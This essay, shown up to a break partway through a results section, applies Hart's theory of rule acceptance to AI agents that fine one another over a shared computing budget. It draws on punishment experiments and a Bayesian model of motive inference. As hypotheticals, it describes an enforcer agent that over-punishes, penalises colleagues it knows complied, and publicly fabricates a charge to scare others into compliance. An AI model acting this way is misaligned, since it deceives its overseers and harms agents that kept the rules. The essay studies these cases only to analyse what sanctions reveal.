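# Whether harsh or misdirected sanctions still show that an AI agent accepts a rule

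## Hart's account of accepting a rule, and why criticism counts as evidence

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) used "accepting a rule" to mean using it as a standard for one's own conduct and other people's. *The Concept of Law* (1961) put this attitude at the centre of its explanation of law, and Hart held that people who have it show it by criticising those who deviate. The same test seems usable on AI agents, which are language models that have tools and a goal and act over many steps with little supervision, often among other agents. If one agent penalises another for breaking a rule, that looks like a sign that the first accepts the rule. But agents, like people, can impose harsh or misdirected penalties.

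Suppose several agents share a budget of computing time, under a rule that each must label its jobs with a project name. One agent, the enforcer, can dock the others' allowances. When a colleague leaves the label off a job that runs for four seconds, the enforcer docks that colleague a week's allowance and tells it that jobs ought to carry labels. The next day the enforcer docks the same amount from a colleague that labelled everything. If it had made one modest deduction from the first colleague and stopped, most observers would say that it accepts the labelling rule. The two penalties it actually imposed are harder to interpret. The enforcer may accept the rule but judge amounts and facts poorly, or its penalties may have had little to do with the rule.

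### Habits and rules

Hart wanted to show what was missing from the theory of John Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist who explained law as the orders of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of the book, Hart imagines a king, Rex, who dies after his subjects have obeyed him for years. Rex's son then issues his first order. Nobody has a habit of obeying the son yet, so on Austin's theory the order is not law until a new habit forms. In actual monarchies, the son has the right to legislate from the first day because people already accept a rule about who succeeds. No amount of habit could have given him that right, so Hart had to explain what acceptance adds to habit.

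Hart compares a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group that has a rule that men bare their heads in church. In both, most people do the same thing most of the time, and an observer could record the regularity. Hart finds three differences. First, someone who skips the cinema has done nothing that calls for criticism, while a man who keeps his hat on is criticized or pressed to take it off. Second, people regard keeping the hat on as a good reason for the criticism, and except for a minority of hardened offenders, those who are criticized agree. Third, at least some of the churchgoers regard baring the head as a standard for the whole group, whereas the cinema-goers need not think of their habit this way or even know that the others go.

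Hart calls this last feature the internal aspect of rules, and illustrates it with chess. Players do more than move the queen in the same way; each has views about how everyone ought to move it. Hart's phrase for their attitude is a "critical reflective attitude" towards a pattern of behaviour as a common standard, and he names three signs of it:

- criticism of those who deviate, including criticism of oneself;
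- demands that others conform;
- acknowledgement that such criticism and such demands are justified, including when one is on the receiving end.

People usually express all three with the words "ought", "must", "right" and "wrong". Hart grants that people who accept a rule often feel bound by it, but he thinks the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting it. On his account, we can therefore ask whether an AI agent accepts a rule without first settling whether it feels anything.

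The following chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, calls this attitude the internal point of view, the name by which it is better known. Hart contrasts it with the position of an observer who watches a busy street and notes that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign that drivers will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. The observer can also learn to predict that rule-breakers will meet hostility, and could use that knowledge to live safely among the group, but those who accept the rule see a violation as "a reason for hostility" and not merely a basis for predicting it.

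Criticism is better evidence of accepting a rule than plain compliance is, because compliance has too many other possible causes. Hart writes in *The Foundations of a Legal System* that a person may obey from fear of the consequences or from inertia, "without being disposed to criticize either himself or others for deviations". Someone who pays taxes only to stay out of prison has no reason, on that ground alone, to mind whether a neighbour pays. Criticising the neighbour takes effort and invites a quarrel, so a taxpayer who does it anyway probably has some motive beyond fear of punishment, and acceptance of the rule is an obvious candidate. The same reasoning applies to all sanctions, meaning any penalty or criticism that someone directs at another in response to what the other did, from a rebuke to a fine or exclusion.

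It is only a candidate, though. The taxpayer might dislike the neighbour.

### Acceptance without approval

In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro (2006) explains that accepting a rule, which Hart calls taking the internal point of view, is a practical attitude, a disposition to guide and judge conduct by the rule. Someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises others for failing to, does not criticise others for criticising, and puts the criticism in evaluative language. They need not believe that the rule is morally legitimate, though a good deal of confusion about Hart comes from hearing "accepting" as approval. Being inside the system is not enough for acceptance either. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes is an insider who cares about the law only so far as it may hurt him, and Hart meant to contrast him with people who accept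 the rules.

Hart said that people who accept a rule regard criticism based on it as legitimate. Shapiro suggests, in the third item on his list, that they signal this partly by leaving the critics alone. An enforcer that fined anyone who pointed out a breach would be giving evidence that it did not accept the rule, no matter how many rule-breakers it also fined.

Hart says that acceptance can rest on many different grounds. In the ninth chapter, *Laws and Morals*, he names four: long-term self-interest, disinterested concern for others, an attitude inherited from tradition without reflection, and the wish to do as others do. He adds that people may examine their consciences, conclude that morally they ought not to accept the system, and still accept it. Shapiro gives the example of a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary.

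Some philosophers have thought this too permissive. Neil MacCormick and Richard Holton argued that a person who takes the internal point of view must see reasons in favour of the rule, that only moral reasons would suffice, and hence that acceptance requires some moral endorsement. Kaplan (2017), in *Attitude and the Normativity of Law*, rejects the first of these claims. Kaplan argues that to accept a rule is to treat it as a source of reasons for and against particular acts, which is different from holding that there are reasons for having the rule. For example, most people eat cereal with milk, and most eat it with a spoon. Others find it odd if someone pours orange juice on it, but improper if someone scoops it up by hand. They judge the scooping by a standard, and they can do so without any opinion about what justifies the standard. Kaplan seems right, at least as a reading of Hart,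 because Hart counts an unreflecting traditional attitude as sufficient for acceptance, and hardly anyone would offer that attitude as a reason in a rule's favour.

A bad motive therefore does not by itself disprove that an agent accepts a rule. The enforcing agent might care about labels only because accurate ones leave it more computing time, or it might enforce the rule to impress its operator. On Hart's account, it could still accept the rule, as the salaried judge does, as long as it guides its own conduct by the rule and treats a missing label as a reason for criticism.

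That proviso matters because a motive can explain why someone adopted the rule or why they imposed this sanction on this target. Hart allows almost any motive for adopting the rule, but he is stricter about motives for the sanction. Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, notes that Hart italicises "reason" more than any other noun in his book, and quotes the passage where Hart describes a judge who takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the "reason and justification for punishing the offender". A judge who took up the law for money can fit that description, but one who would have jailed the defendant regardless of the breach does not fit it in that case, even if the defendant is guilty.

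Even a sanction that does respond to the breach shows only part of what Hart meant. In *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, Baurmann (2009) divides the internal point of view into a preference that the rule bind the other members of the group ("in the enforcement sense") and a preference that it bind oneself ("in the compliance sense"). A person can coherently hold the first without the second, for example by wanting everybody else to pay their taxes but not wanting to pay their own. Hart requires both. A fine that an agent imposes on a colleague is direct evidence of the enforcement preference but little evidence of the compliance preference, which is why Hart also includes self-criticism among the signs of acceptance.

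### From the sanction to the attitude

The inference at issue is that an agent that sanctions deviation from a rule probably accepts the rule. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which one compares the hypotheses that would account for an observation and provisionally believes the one that accounts for it best. It would be invalid as a deduction, because Hart's claim runs from acceptance to criticism and can't simply be reversed. Similarly, wet streets don't prove that it has rained, but they are good evidence of rain in a town with no street-cleaning lorries. How strongly a sanction supports acceptance likewise depends on what other causes were present that could have produced it.

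Hart used the evidence in easier conditions. He was asking whether a group has a rule, and a group supplies many acts of criticism by many people, along with the reactions of those on the receiving end. He declined to say how many members must treat the behaviour as a standard, or how often, and compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald. With a single agent an observer may have two fines and a message to go on. (Hart's theory has its critics as an account of what rules are, but the inference needs only his description of how acceptance shows itself.)

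An AI agent's sanctions can also have explanations that hardly arise for a churchgoer, most obviously that the agent was instructed to impose them. An operator may have told the enforcer to fine any agent with an unlabelled job. With respect to the labelling rule, the enforcer may then be like Hart's merely obedient citizen, who does what the order requires and holds no view about what others should do. It may accept a different rule, such as one that tells it to follow its operator, but the fine doesn't show whether it does.

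An AI agent's criticism may also be imitation. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, which includes a great deal of reproof. Put in the role of an enforcer, a model may produce what enforcers in that text tend to produce. This weakens Hart's vocabulary of "ought" and "wrong" as evidence more than anything else on his list. When a churchgoer tells a man that he ought to take off his hat, the sentence is some evidence that the churchgoer has a view about hats. A model that has learnt from millions of such sentences can easily produce another, so the words alone are weaker evidence, and whom the agent sanctions, how heavily, and what would make it stop matter more.

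Training reward is a third possibility. After the first stage of training, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model towards whatever scores well. If the people or programs doing the scoring favoured vigilance, or a training task rewarded each reported violation, the model may have learned a tendency to report violations that depends only loosely on whether any occurred. That tendency would explain the second fine in the example rather well, whereas acceptance of the labelling rule would explain it only with an additional assumption, such as that the agent misread the log.

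None of this rules out acceptance, because Hart's list of motives for accepting a rule includes the wish to do as others do and an attitude inherited without reflection. Children also get most of their rules through imitation and reward, and nobody concludes that they never come to accept any. So an agent can accept a rule even if training produced its disposition to sanction. Training becomes a rival explanation when it produces the sanction without the rest of what Hart describes. For example, two agents might issue identical fines for a missing label. One does so from a disposition that also makes it label its own jobs and would lead it to withdraw the fine if it found that the label was there all along. The other has only learnt to sound strict. An observer could not tell them apart from a single fine, but might from a long run of sanctions, if the cases varied enough and the observer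 knew exactly what each target had done.

### Two games that produce such a record

Laboratory experiments provide that kind of run. The experimenter defines what counts as cooperation, sees what every player did, and can quantify every sanction.

In a public goods game each player does best by keeping money back, though all do best if everyone contributes. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a version with four players who each receive 20 tokens. Every player decides, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to put into a group project and how many to keep. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player's earnings before any punishment are therefore

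20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of all four).

If everyone contributes everything, the total is 80 and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, the total is 60, so the three contributors earn 24 each and the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so each player earns more by keeping it, whatever the others do.

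In the punishment stage, the players learn what the others contributed, and each may assign every other player between zero and ten deduction points. Each point takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. The same groups of four play for ten rounds. The players are anonymous, and no one learns who punished them.

Four deduction points are a rough benchmark for severity. By keeping 20 tokens, the free rider gains 12 more than it would have earned under full cooperation, and four points remove exactly 12. Any further points leave the free rider worse off than a contributor in a fully cooperative group. The three contributors can easily exceed four, because they can assign up to thirty points between them and they decide simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices. A contributor who assigns all four points alone drops from 24 tokens to 20, while the other two keep their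 24. The rules also allow a player to assign points to someone who contributed everything, as the enforcer did in its second fine.

Because the groups stay together, a contributor may punish a free rider in an early round for later gain. If the punishment frightens the free rider into contributing, the contributor receives 0.4 of every extra token from then on. The contributor may also be retaliating, since the free rider has cost each contributor 8 tokens. Accepting a norm of contributing is therefore one of several possible explanations for punishment in this game.

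Third-party punishment games rule out some other motives for punishing, because the punisher is an observer whom the act did not harm. In a common version, player A has 100 points and may give player B, who has none, any round sum up to 50. Player C has 50 points and can spend them to reduce A's earnings by three points for each one spent. If A gives half, all three players hold 50. If A gives nothing and C spends ten points, A ends with 70, B with nothing and C with 40. The three play once, without knowing one another's identities, so C has no loss to avenge, no reputation to build and no later round to profit from. Experimenters often ask C to state in advance how many points to spend at each level of giving. Each person's answers then show whether the sanction grows with the breach and whether it falls to zero when A shares equally.

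C may still be punishing out of envy, and not for B's sake or the norm's, because A is richer than C whenever A gives less than half. The design also relies on C's points being worth money to a student. They are worth nothing to a language model in the same role unless the experimenter ties them to something it pursues, so an observer learns less from a model's willingness to spend them than from a student's.

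## Ways a sanction can go wrong, and which of them fit acceptance of the rule

The enforcer's second penalty in the computing example, on the colleague that had labelled everything, could mean several things, depending on what the enforcer believed and what it was objecting to. Together with the first penalty, that makes four cases to separate:

- The colleague left the label off a four-second job, and the enforcer docks a week's allowance. This is over-punishment, a sanction on a real offender that is more severe than the breach warrants.
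- The colleague labelled all its jobs, but a fault in the logging software lost one of the labels, and the enforcer docks the colleague for leaving it off.
- The colleague labelled all its jobs but ran a long one at the busiest hour of the day. The group has no rule against that. The enforcer thinks nobody should do it, and docks the colleague for it.
- The colleague labelled all its jobs. The enforcer has read the labels, has no other complaint, and docks the colleague anyway.

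Hart, quoted in Webber's *Some Internal Points of View and the Study of Law* (2012), says that the standard case is sometimes "a complex of normally concomitant but distinct elements", and that the doubtful case lacks one or more of them. An ordinary fine is such a complex, in which the target broke a rule, the enforcer believes that it did, the group shares the rule, and the amount suits the breach. Whether a faulty fine can still be evidence of acceptance depends on which element is missing.

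### Honest mistakes

Hart's definition of punishment, from his essay *Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment*, leaves room for mistakes because it covers punishment "of an actual or supposed offender for his offence". *What is punishment?* (Thomsen 2022) calls the definition arguably the classical one. In the standard case, punishment involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant, and it is for an offence against legal rules. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system whose rule the offender broke.

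Because of the words "or supposed", a court that convicts the wrong person after an honest trial has still punished that person. A mistaken sanction can likewise show acceptance of a rule, since people can only act on what they believe the facts to be. If a churchgoer rebukes a man for keeping his hat on, and then sees that the hat is a bandage, the rule about hats was still the reason for the rebuke. So a deduction for a label that the software lost is about as good evidence of accepting the labelling rule as a deduction for a label that really was missing, though it may also be evidence of carelessness.

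Thomsen also describes the reverse of an honest mistake. A gangster has a friendly judge convict a business rival of several crimes, and neither the gangster nor the judge knows that she actually committed them. She is guilty, but her guilt played no part in the conviction. Similarly, an enforcer might make up an accusation that a colleague left off a label, when the colleague had in fact done so. An observer who checked only whether each target had broken the rule would count this penalty as correct and the honest mistake as a failure, and would misjudge the enforcer's attitude in both cases.

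Some sincere mistakes are less innocent than others. An enforcer that never opens the log may sincerely suppose that a colleague has broken the rule, but if it would have supposed so whatever the log contained, its penalties have little to do with labels. In another of Thomsen's cases, a schoolmaster canes a girl for breaking the school's regulations and, a year later, canes her sister, who has done nothing, because she seems to have the same wilful character. AI agents are more likely than sisters to be treated this way, because many of them may be copies of one model. If the enforcer docks one copy because another copy's record leads it to infer that this one has probably omitted labels too, it has made a reckless mistake about a breach. If it docks the copy merely for being the kind of agent that would omit them, it is not responding even to a supposed breach.

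Hart's definition of punishment, read literally, doesn't cover AI agents because it requires human punishers and a legal system. Hart offered it only as an account of the standard case, and Thomsen finds the human requirement strange because an intelligent alien could presumably punish. Still, someone might conclude that an AI agent's deductions are not punishment and therefore are not evidence of which rules it accepts.

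Hart warns against arguments of this sort in the same essay, and calls them the "definitional stop". His example is a reply that utilitarians could make to critics who say that if good effects justify punishment, they would sometimes justify punishing an innocent person. The reply is that punishment is by definition for an offence, so nobody can punish the innocent. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, points out that people do punish on mistaken suspicion, and punish groups for what one member did. More importantly, he argues, even if the utilitarians' definition were right, we could still ask why anyone should keep a practice that spares the innocent instead of, say, detaining whoever seems dangerous. *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* also accepts the phrase "punishing the innocent", as a secondary usage that drops one of the usual criteria for punishment.

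The enforcer's colleagues want to know whether it will label its own jobs tomorrow and leave them alone if they label theirs. To answer that, we have to look at why it docked them. The same shortcut of settling the matter by definition wouldn't help them. If we defined accepting a rule to include sanctioning only those who break it, the enforcer's second deduction would prove that it doesn't accept the labelling rule. We could also define a sanction as a response to what the target did, so that taking allowance from a compliant colleague wouldn't count as one.

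### When the enforcer knows that the target complied

The argument that a misdirected sanction shows a lack of acceptance can be set out like this:

1. To accept a rule is, among other things, to treat deviation from it as a reason for criticism.
2. So a sanction is evidence of acceptance only if the enforcer imposed it because of a deviation.
3. The target of a misdirected sanction did not deviate.
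4. So the enforcer did not impose the sanction because of a deviation.
5. So the sanction is no evidence that the enforcer accepts the rule.
6. So the enforcer does not accept the rule.

Line 4 does not follow from line 3, because an enforcer may sanction a target that it mistakenly believes has deviated. To repair the argument, we should change line 3 to specify that the enforcer *knew* that the target had not deviated. The argument then works reasonably well through line 5, but line 6 still doesn't follow. A referee who takes a bribe to send off one player may apply the rules faithfully for the rest of the season. To reach line 6, we would need the further premise that nobody who accepts a rule would knowingly sanction someone who had kept it.

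An example from the American philosopher John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, puts that premise in doubt. E. F. Carritt had objected that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if some very cruel crime had become common, none of the criminals could be caught, and everyone would believe the man was guilty. Rawls replied that Carritt had not said who would have the authority to do this, and described the institution it would require, which he called "telishment". Its officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man whenever they think this is in society's best interests, provided there is a wave of similar offences at the time. The officials are judges of the higher courts, who consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature.

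Rawls thought a utilitarian justification of "telishment", his name for deliberately "punishing" the innocent, was most unlikely. It would be hard to check the officials or limit their discretion. Other citizens would not know whether a convicted man had been punished or telished, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether they might be next. Rawls compared punishment to a price system, which gives people a motive to avoid some actions. He thought an institution for "punishing" the innocent would have about as much point as a price system in which prices changed at random from day to day. Rawls does say that, by definition, the innocent can be punished only by mistake, and that doing it deliberately involves fraud, but he still asks whether anyone could justify the practice.

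His question was about justification, not what the officials accept, but the officials are a good counterexample to the missing premise. A judge might never have stolen anything, sentence robbers whenever the police catch them, and think that everyone should leave other people's property alone. During a wave of robberies, this judge might telish an innocent man, knowingly sending him to prison so that the robberies will stop. It would be odd to say that the judge doesn't accept the rule against robbery, since concern for that rule is part of why the man is in prison.

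An AI agent could do the same. Suppose that half the jobs on the shared machines have no labels, and the agent enforcing the labelling rule cannot tell who is running them. It picks a colleague that has labelled all its jobs correctly, publicly accuses it of leaving labels off, and docks it a week's allowance. The other agents get scared and start labelling their jobs.

It is harder to say how much evidence of acceptance this provides. The enforcer evidently wants the others to conform, which Baurmann calls a preference in the enforcement sense. But an operator whose bonus depended on the number of labelled jobs would also want that, without regarding labels as a standard for anyone. The accusation adds no evidence because it is a lie. The enforcer has already read the label that it says its colleague ought to have added.

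So line 5 is roughly right about sanctions the enforcer imposes knowing that the target complied. Such a sanction alone gives little or no support to acceptance, and the evidence for acceptance has to come from elsewhere, such as how the enforcer labels its own jobs and treats real offenders. The sanction also counts somewhat against acceptance, since a grudge or a reward for each penalty would explain it more readily. Line 6 is still too strong, because an enforcer may occasionally have a motive like the judge's.

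Collective punishment comes closer to what Hart describes. In Thomsen's example, a soldier on a training course sneaks out at night to eat at a diner, and the instructor halves the next day's rations for every other member of the squad. An enforcer might likewise dock a whole team because one member left off a label. The enforcer knows the other members did not break the rule, but it would have docked nobody without the breach, so it is at least treating the deviation as a reason to act against someone. Thomsen notes that the squad may also share responsibility for enforcing the regulations, in which case its members failed in a duty of their own.

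### The rule and the rules about enforcing it

The judge who knowingly punishes an innocent man to deter others seems to accept the rule against robbery but to violate a different rule, about whom a court may condemn. Rules about who may sanction whom, for what and how severely are called metanorms.

According to a note in Rawls's paper, Jeremy Bentham held that every provision in criminal law for punishing an offence has an opposing provision that limits punishment. The first aims to punish guilt and the second to preserve innocence, for example by forbidding a judge to have a thief hanged without a proper conviction. A judge who hangs a thief without a trial has broken a rule for judges, but he has not stolen anything and may detest theft more than most people do.

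Hart also separated the question of what conduct we may punish from the question of how severely we should punish it. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen had argued that the criminal law must be partly a condemnation of vice, because courts take wickedness into account when they set sentences. According to Feinberg's *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Hart replied that Stephen had confused these two "distinct and independent" questions. Someone can hold that only harmful conduct should be a crime and still let the offender's wickedness influence the length of the sentence.

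Hart's theory of law probably offers the best argument for the separation. In the posthumous *Postscript* to *The Concept of Law*, he returns to his imagined society that has rules of conduct but no courts and enforces its rules only through diffuse social pressure. Law adds secondary rules to such a society, including rules for enforcing its standards. The members already accept their rules of conduct before this addition, so people can accept a rule without having settled rules about enforcement.

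If the separation holds, the week's deduction for a four-second job violates a metanorm but does not settle whether the enforcer accepts the labelling rule. The enforcer correctly identified the breach and who committed it. It may have misjudged the proper amount, or the group may never have agreed on one.

One of three objections to the separation comes from Hart's own description of acceptance. The *Postscript* says that people who accept a rule use it as a standard that can "legitimate demands and various forms of pressure for conformity". Regarding pressure as legitimate presumably requires some idea of how much pressure would be legitimate. If an enforcer would permanently shut down a colleague over one missing label, it is hard to believe that the enforcer is criticising the colleague for the label at all.

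Another objection is that severity helps determine what the rule is. In *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin (1972) says that the example of hats in church can be turned into a rule that imposes a duty by stipulating that the social pressure to conform is severe. If the enforcer treats labelling as a serious duty and everyone else treats it as housekeeping, they may not accept quite the same rule.

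To an observer, the most serious objection seems to be that the separation could excuse any wrongful sanction. The agent's defender can always say that the agent accepts the rule and merely has trouble with the metanorm.

This last objection can be answered by keeping one requirement within acceptance itself, which is that the enforcer must impose the sanction because it believes the target deviated. The amount, the procedure and the authority to sanction can then belong to the metanorms. This division follows Hart, who makes treating deviation as the reason for criticism central to acceptance but leaves the amount of criticism largely open. The week's deduction is then compatible with acceptance, but docking a colleague that the enforcer knows has complied is not. The point about severity matters less than it first appears to, because two people can disagree about how bad it is to be late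 and both accept that the meeting starts at nine. The objection from legitimacy does have force in extreme cases, where the penalty is so large that the breach looks like a pretext.

Violating a metanorm also doesn't prove that the enforcer rejects it. In Gardner's account, Hart thought that the rule against punishing the innocent could sometimes be overridden, but that whoever overrode it would sacrifice something different in kind from the benefit gained, and ought to regret it. Hart thought that Rawls's utilitarian could see only a smaller amount of utility exchanged for a larger one. Gardner replies that regret makes sense whenever we fail to do something we had a reason to do, even if all our reasons come from a single value. On either view, a judge could knowingly punish an innocent man and still accept the rule against it. An enforcer that broke a metanorm it still accepted might tell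 its operator what it had done and restore the allowance once the emergency was over.

### Rules that nobody else holds

The deduction for running a long job at the busiest hour is almost no evidence about whether the enforcer accepts the labelling rule, because the enforcer never objected to the labels. But if the enforcer keeps its own long jobs out of the busy hours and docks every colleague that does not, it behaves very much like someone who accepts a rule about when to run long jobs, although no one else in the group has such a rule.

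Hart's original theory has trouble with this. It is called the practice theory because it explains the existence of a social rule by what people do and their attitude to it. *In Defense of Hart’s Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan 2021) states the theory as requiring that enough members of a group regularly do the thing and that enough of them take the internal point of view towards the pattern, so one enforcer is not enough.

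Dworkin objects to the practice theory with the example of a vegetarian who says that we have no right to kill animals for food, because a fundamental moral rule forbids taking life. No social rule forbids this, as the vegetarian knows and is complaining about. A defender of the practice theory might say that the vegetarian means that society ought to have such a rule. Dworkin replies that the vegetarian gives the duty to respect life as the reason society should adopt the rule, and so must think that the duty already exists.

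Dworkin adds that even when everyone agrees on a rule, the rule may not depend on that agreement. Churchgoers may think that they would have no duty to take off their hats without the custom, but that they would have a duty not to lie even if most people lied. Dworkin calls the first case conventional morality and the second concurrent morality, and argues that the practice theory misdescribes the second.

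Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and former student of Hart's, also rejected the practice theory in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999, first published in 1975). He objected that there are rules nobody practises and widely accepted reasons that are not rules. Kaplan illustrates such reasons with a baseball version of an example by Geoffrey Warnock. When a weak batter is up, the fielders move in, and people criticise a fielder who stays back. When a batter has had three strikes, he leaves, and people would criticise him if he stayed. Both patterns seem to meet Hart's conditions, but only the second is a rule. Two defenders of Hart, Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, answer that there is a rule for the fielders too, though not one of the rules of baseball. Raz and others also objected that facts about behaviour and attitudes cannot explain why anyone ought to do what a rule requires.

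Raz himself holds that a rule combines a reason to do something with an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain competing considerations. This helps to distinguish an enforcer that has a rule about busy hours from one that merely thinks they are a bad time for long jobs. The enforcer with the rule would disregard at least some of the reasons for running a long job at noon, whereas the other would weigh up each job and run an important one then.

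Hart conceded much of this in the *Postscript*. He agreed that he had ignored the difference between convention and shared conviction, and that his theory applied only to rules that people accept partly because others conform to them. He no longer thought it a sound explanation of morality, "either individual or social", but he still defended it for social customs and for the rule by which a country's courts identify its law. He also rejected what he took to be Dworkin's alternative, that a rule exists only if there are good moral grounds for following it. Hart said that societies can plainly accept iniquitous rules, such as those that keep people of certain colours out of parks and off beaches.

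After this concession, we can't use the practice theory to decide whether an agent with a private rule accepts it. But Hart's description of the attitude still applies, because one person can use a standard to guide and criticise conduct without a group. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, notes that the theory can be adapted to personal rules, and argues that having a rule is a matter of attitude alone, so it doesn't require a group. For Perry, a person has a rule when they accept that something ought to be done, meaning they act as if they believed it, whether or not they do.

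The busy-hour deduction can therefore be evidence that the enforcer accepts a rule, but that rule is the enforcer's own, not the labelling rule. An observer who knew only about the labelling rule would wrongly record the deduction as punishment of a colleague for complying, and could make the same mistake about a player who punishes a full contributor in a public goods game. The colleague still has a fair complaint. Rawls's definition of legal punishment requires the rule to be on the books before the offence, and most groups have some informal version of this requirement. An enforcer that docks others under an unannounced rule can sincerely accept that rule and still violate the metanorm.

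Private rules are easy to invent after the fact. If the enforcer docks a colleague out of spite, a generous observer can always credit the enforcer with a rule against whatever the colleague was doing. Dworkin's vegetarian is more convincing because we can imagine other evidence of the rule. The vegetarian doesn't eat meat, and could have told us the rule before seeing what was on our plate. An agent should have to meet the same standard before an observer credits it with a private rule.

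It is often unclear whether an agent is enforcing a private rule or its own reading of the shared one. Dworkin imagines the churchgoers split over whether male babies must take off their bonnets. They share a practice but assert different rules, and he argues that there is no social rule about bonnets for either side to rely on. In his view a practice helps to justify a rule rather than constituting one, and people can disagree about how much it justifies.

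Suppose a colleague labels a job "misc" and the enforcer docks the colleague a small amount because "misc" is not the name of a project. The group is evenly split on whether this is right or absurd. This deduction is much better evidence that the enforcer accepts the labelling rule than the deduction for busy hours, because the enforcer's reason comes from the practice of labelling, which lets everyone see where the computing time went. The colleague may accept the rule just as fully but think that "misc" satisfies it.

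## How observers infer a motive from a punishment

A fine takes money from its target, and it is also a message to the target and anyone watching that the punisher objects to what the target did. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found in four experiments that people readily look for this message and pay close attention to it. Participants expected a harmless punishment that communicated the message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. They also expected people to learn more from a punishment whose message was easy to infer.

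The message of the enforcer's first deduction is fairly clear, but the message of the second is not, because that colleague had labelled everything. An observer has to suppose either that the colleague did something else wrong or that the enforcer had another reason to dock it. Harsh punishments raise a similar question even when the target is guilty, because either the act was worse than it looked or the punisher had a motive for being harsh.

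Setayesh Radkani and Rebecca Saxe, cognitive scientists at MIT, think people answer both halves of this question together. In *What people learn from punishment* (2023), they proposed a mathematical model in which the observer imagines how a punisher would choose a punishment, then reasons backwards from the actual choice. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, extended the model and tested it on many more people.

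### What the punisher weighs

The observer imagines an authority that has caught someone doing something and must choose a response, p. It can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly. In the 2025 version, the authority gives each response a total utility, which is a score for how much it likes the consequences:

U_total(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α0 × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α1 × α_self × U_self(p)

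Each U on the right describes one kind of consequence, and the α beside it describes how much this authority cares about it.

- U_target is what the response does to the target. It is zero for doing nothing and negative for any punishment, and harsher punishments make it more negative.
- α_target runs from −0.5 to 0.5. An authority with a positive value wants to spare the target, and one with a negative value wants to hurt it.
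- U_justice is how well the response fits the wrongness of the act. It is zero for a proportionate response and negative for all others.
- α_justice runs from 0 to 1 and is the authority's concern for proportion, which Radkani and Saxe call its justice motive.
- U_self is the direct cost (negative) or benefit (positive) to the authority.
- α_self runs from 0 to 1 and is the authority's selfishness.
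- α0 and α1 are constants, the same for every authority, that put the terms on a common scale.

The 2023 version had no terms for the self, because its stories involved little cost or risk to the authority.

To work out U_justice, the model first calculates how harsh the response is for the act in question:

harshness(p) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(p) + h0

A positive result means that the response is too harsh, a negative result that it is too lenient, and zero that it is proportionate. The slopes η_w and η_t determine how wrongness and pain trade off, and h0 is a constant that the 2025 version added. The signs are easy to get wrong. U_target is negative for a punishment, so subtracting it makes a painful punishment count as harsher. The same punishment should seem less harsh when the act was worse, so η_w has to be negative. Then:

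- U_justice(p) = harshness(p), if harshness(p) is zero or negative;
- U_justice(p) = −γ × harshness(p), if harshness(p) is positive.

The constant γ is the penalty for excess. If γ is greater than 1, the authority minds being too harsh more than being too lenient by the same amount.

Authorities do not always choose the response they like best, so the model uses a softmax rule, in which the probability of each response is proportional to exp(β × U_total(p)). When β is zero, the authority chooses at random, and as β grows, it becomes more likely to choose the response with the highest utility.

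In an invented example, doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly have a U_target of 0, −0.5 and −1. The parameters are η_w = −1, η_t = 1, h0 = 0, α0 = 1, γ = 2 and β = 4, and the example leaves out the self. One authority cares only about proportion (α_justice = 1, α_target = 0), and the other only about hurting the target (α_justice = 0, α_target = −0.5). If the act has a wrongness of 0.5, a harsh punishment has a harshness of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The first authority therefore gives it a utility of −1, compared with 0 for a mild punishment and −0.5 for doing nothing, so under the softmax rule it punishes harshly with a probability of 0.02. The hostile authority gives the harsh punishment a utility of 0.5 whatever the target did.

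| Wrongness of the act | Chance of harsh punishment if the authority cares only about proportion | Chance of harsh punishment if it wants only to hurt the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | under 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 1 (very wrong) | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Suppose an observer sees a harsh punishment. If they already know the act was harmless, they will conclude that the authority is almost certainly hostile. If they already trust the authority to be proportionate, they will conclude that the act was probably very wrong. If they are sure the authority is hostile, they learn nothing about the act, because this authority treats all acts alike.

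Most observers are somewhat unsure about both the act and the authority. The model has them update both beliefs at once with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

Here "motives" stands for the weights α_target, α_justice and α_self, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is what the observer believes about the motives after seeing the response. The last factor is the prior, which is what the observer believed before seeing it. The factor before the prior comes from the softmax rule, using the observer's own estimates of how much each response harms the target and the authority.

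### What people concluded about the punisher

Radkani and Saxe tested the model on 100 adults in the United States, using stories set in five invented societies so that participants would have no existing opinions about the acts. Some stories described the act as common and harmless, rare and annoying, or very rare and seriously harmful. Others left the act unexplained and said whether the authority was motivated by justice. Participants rated the act and the authority before learning how the authority responded, and then again for each of the three responses it might have chosen.

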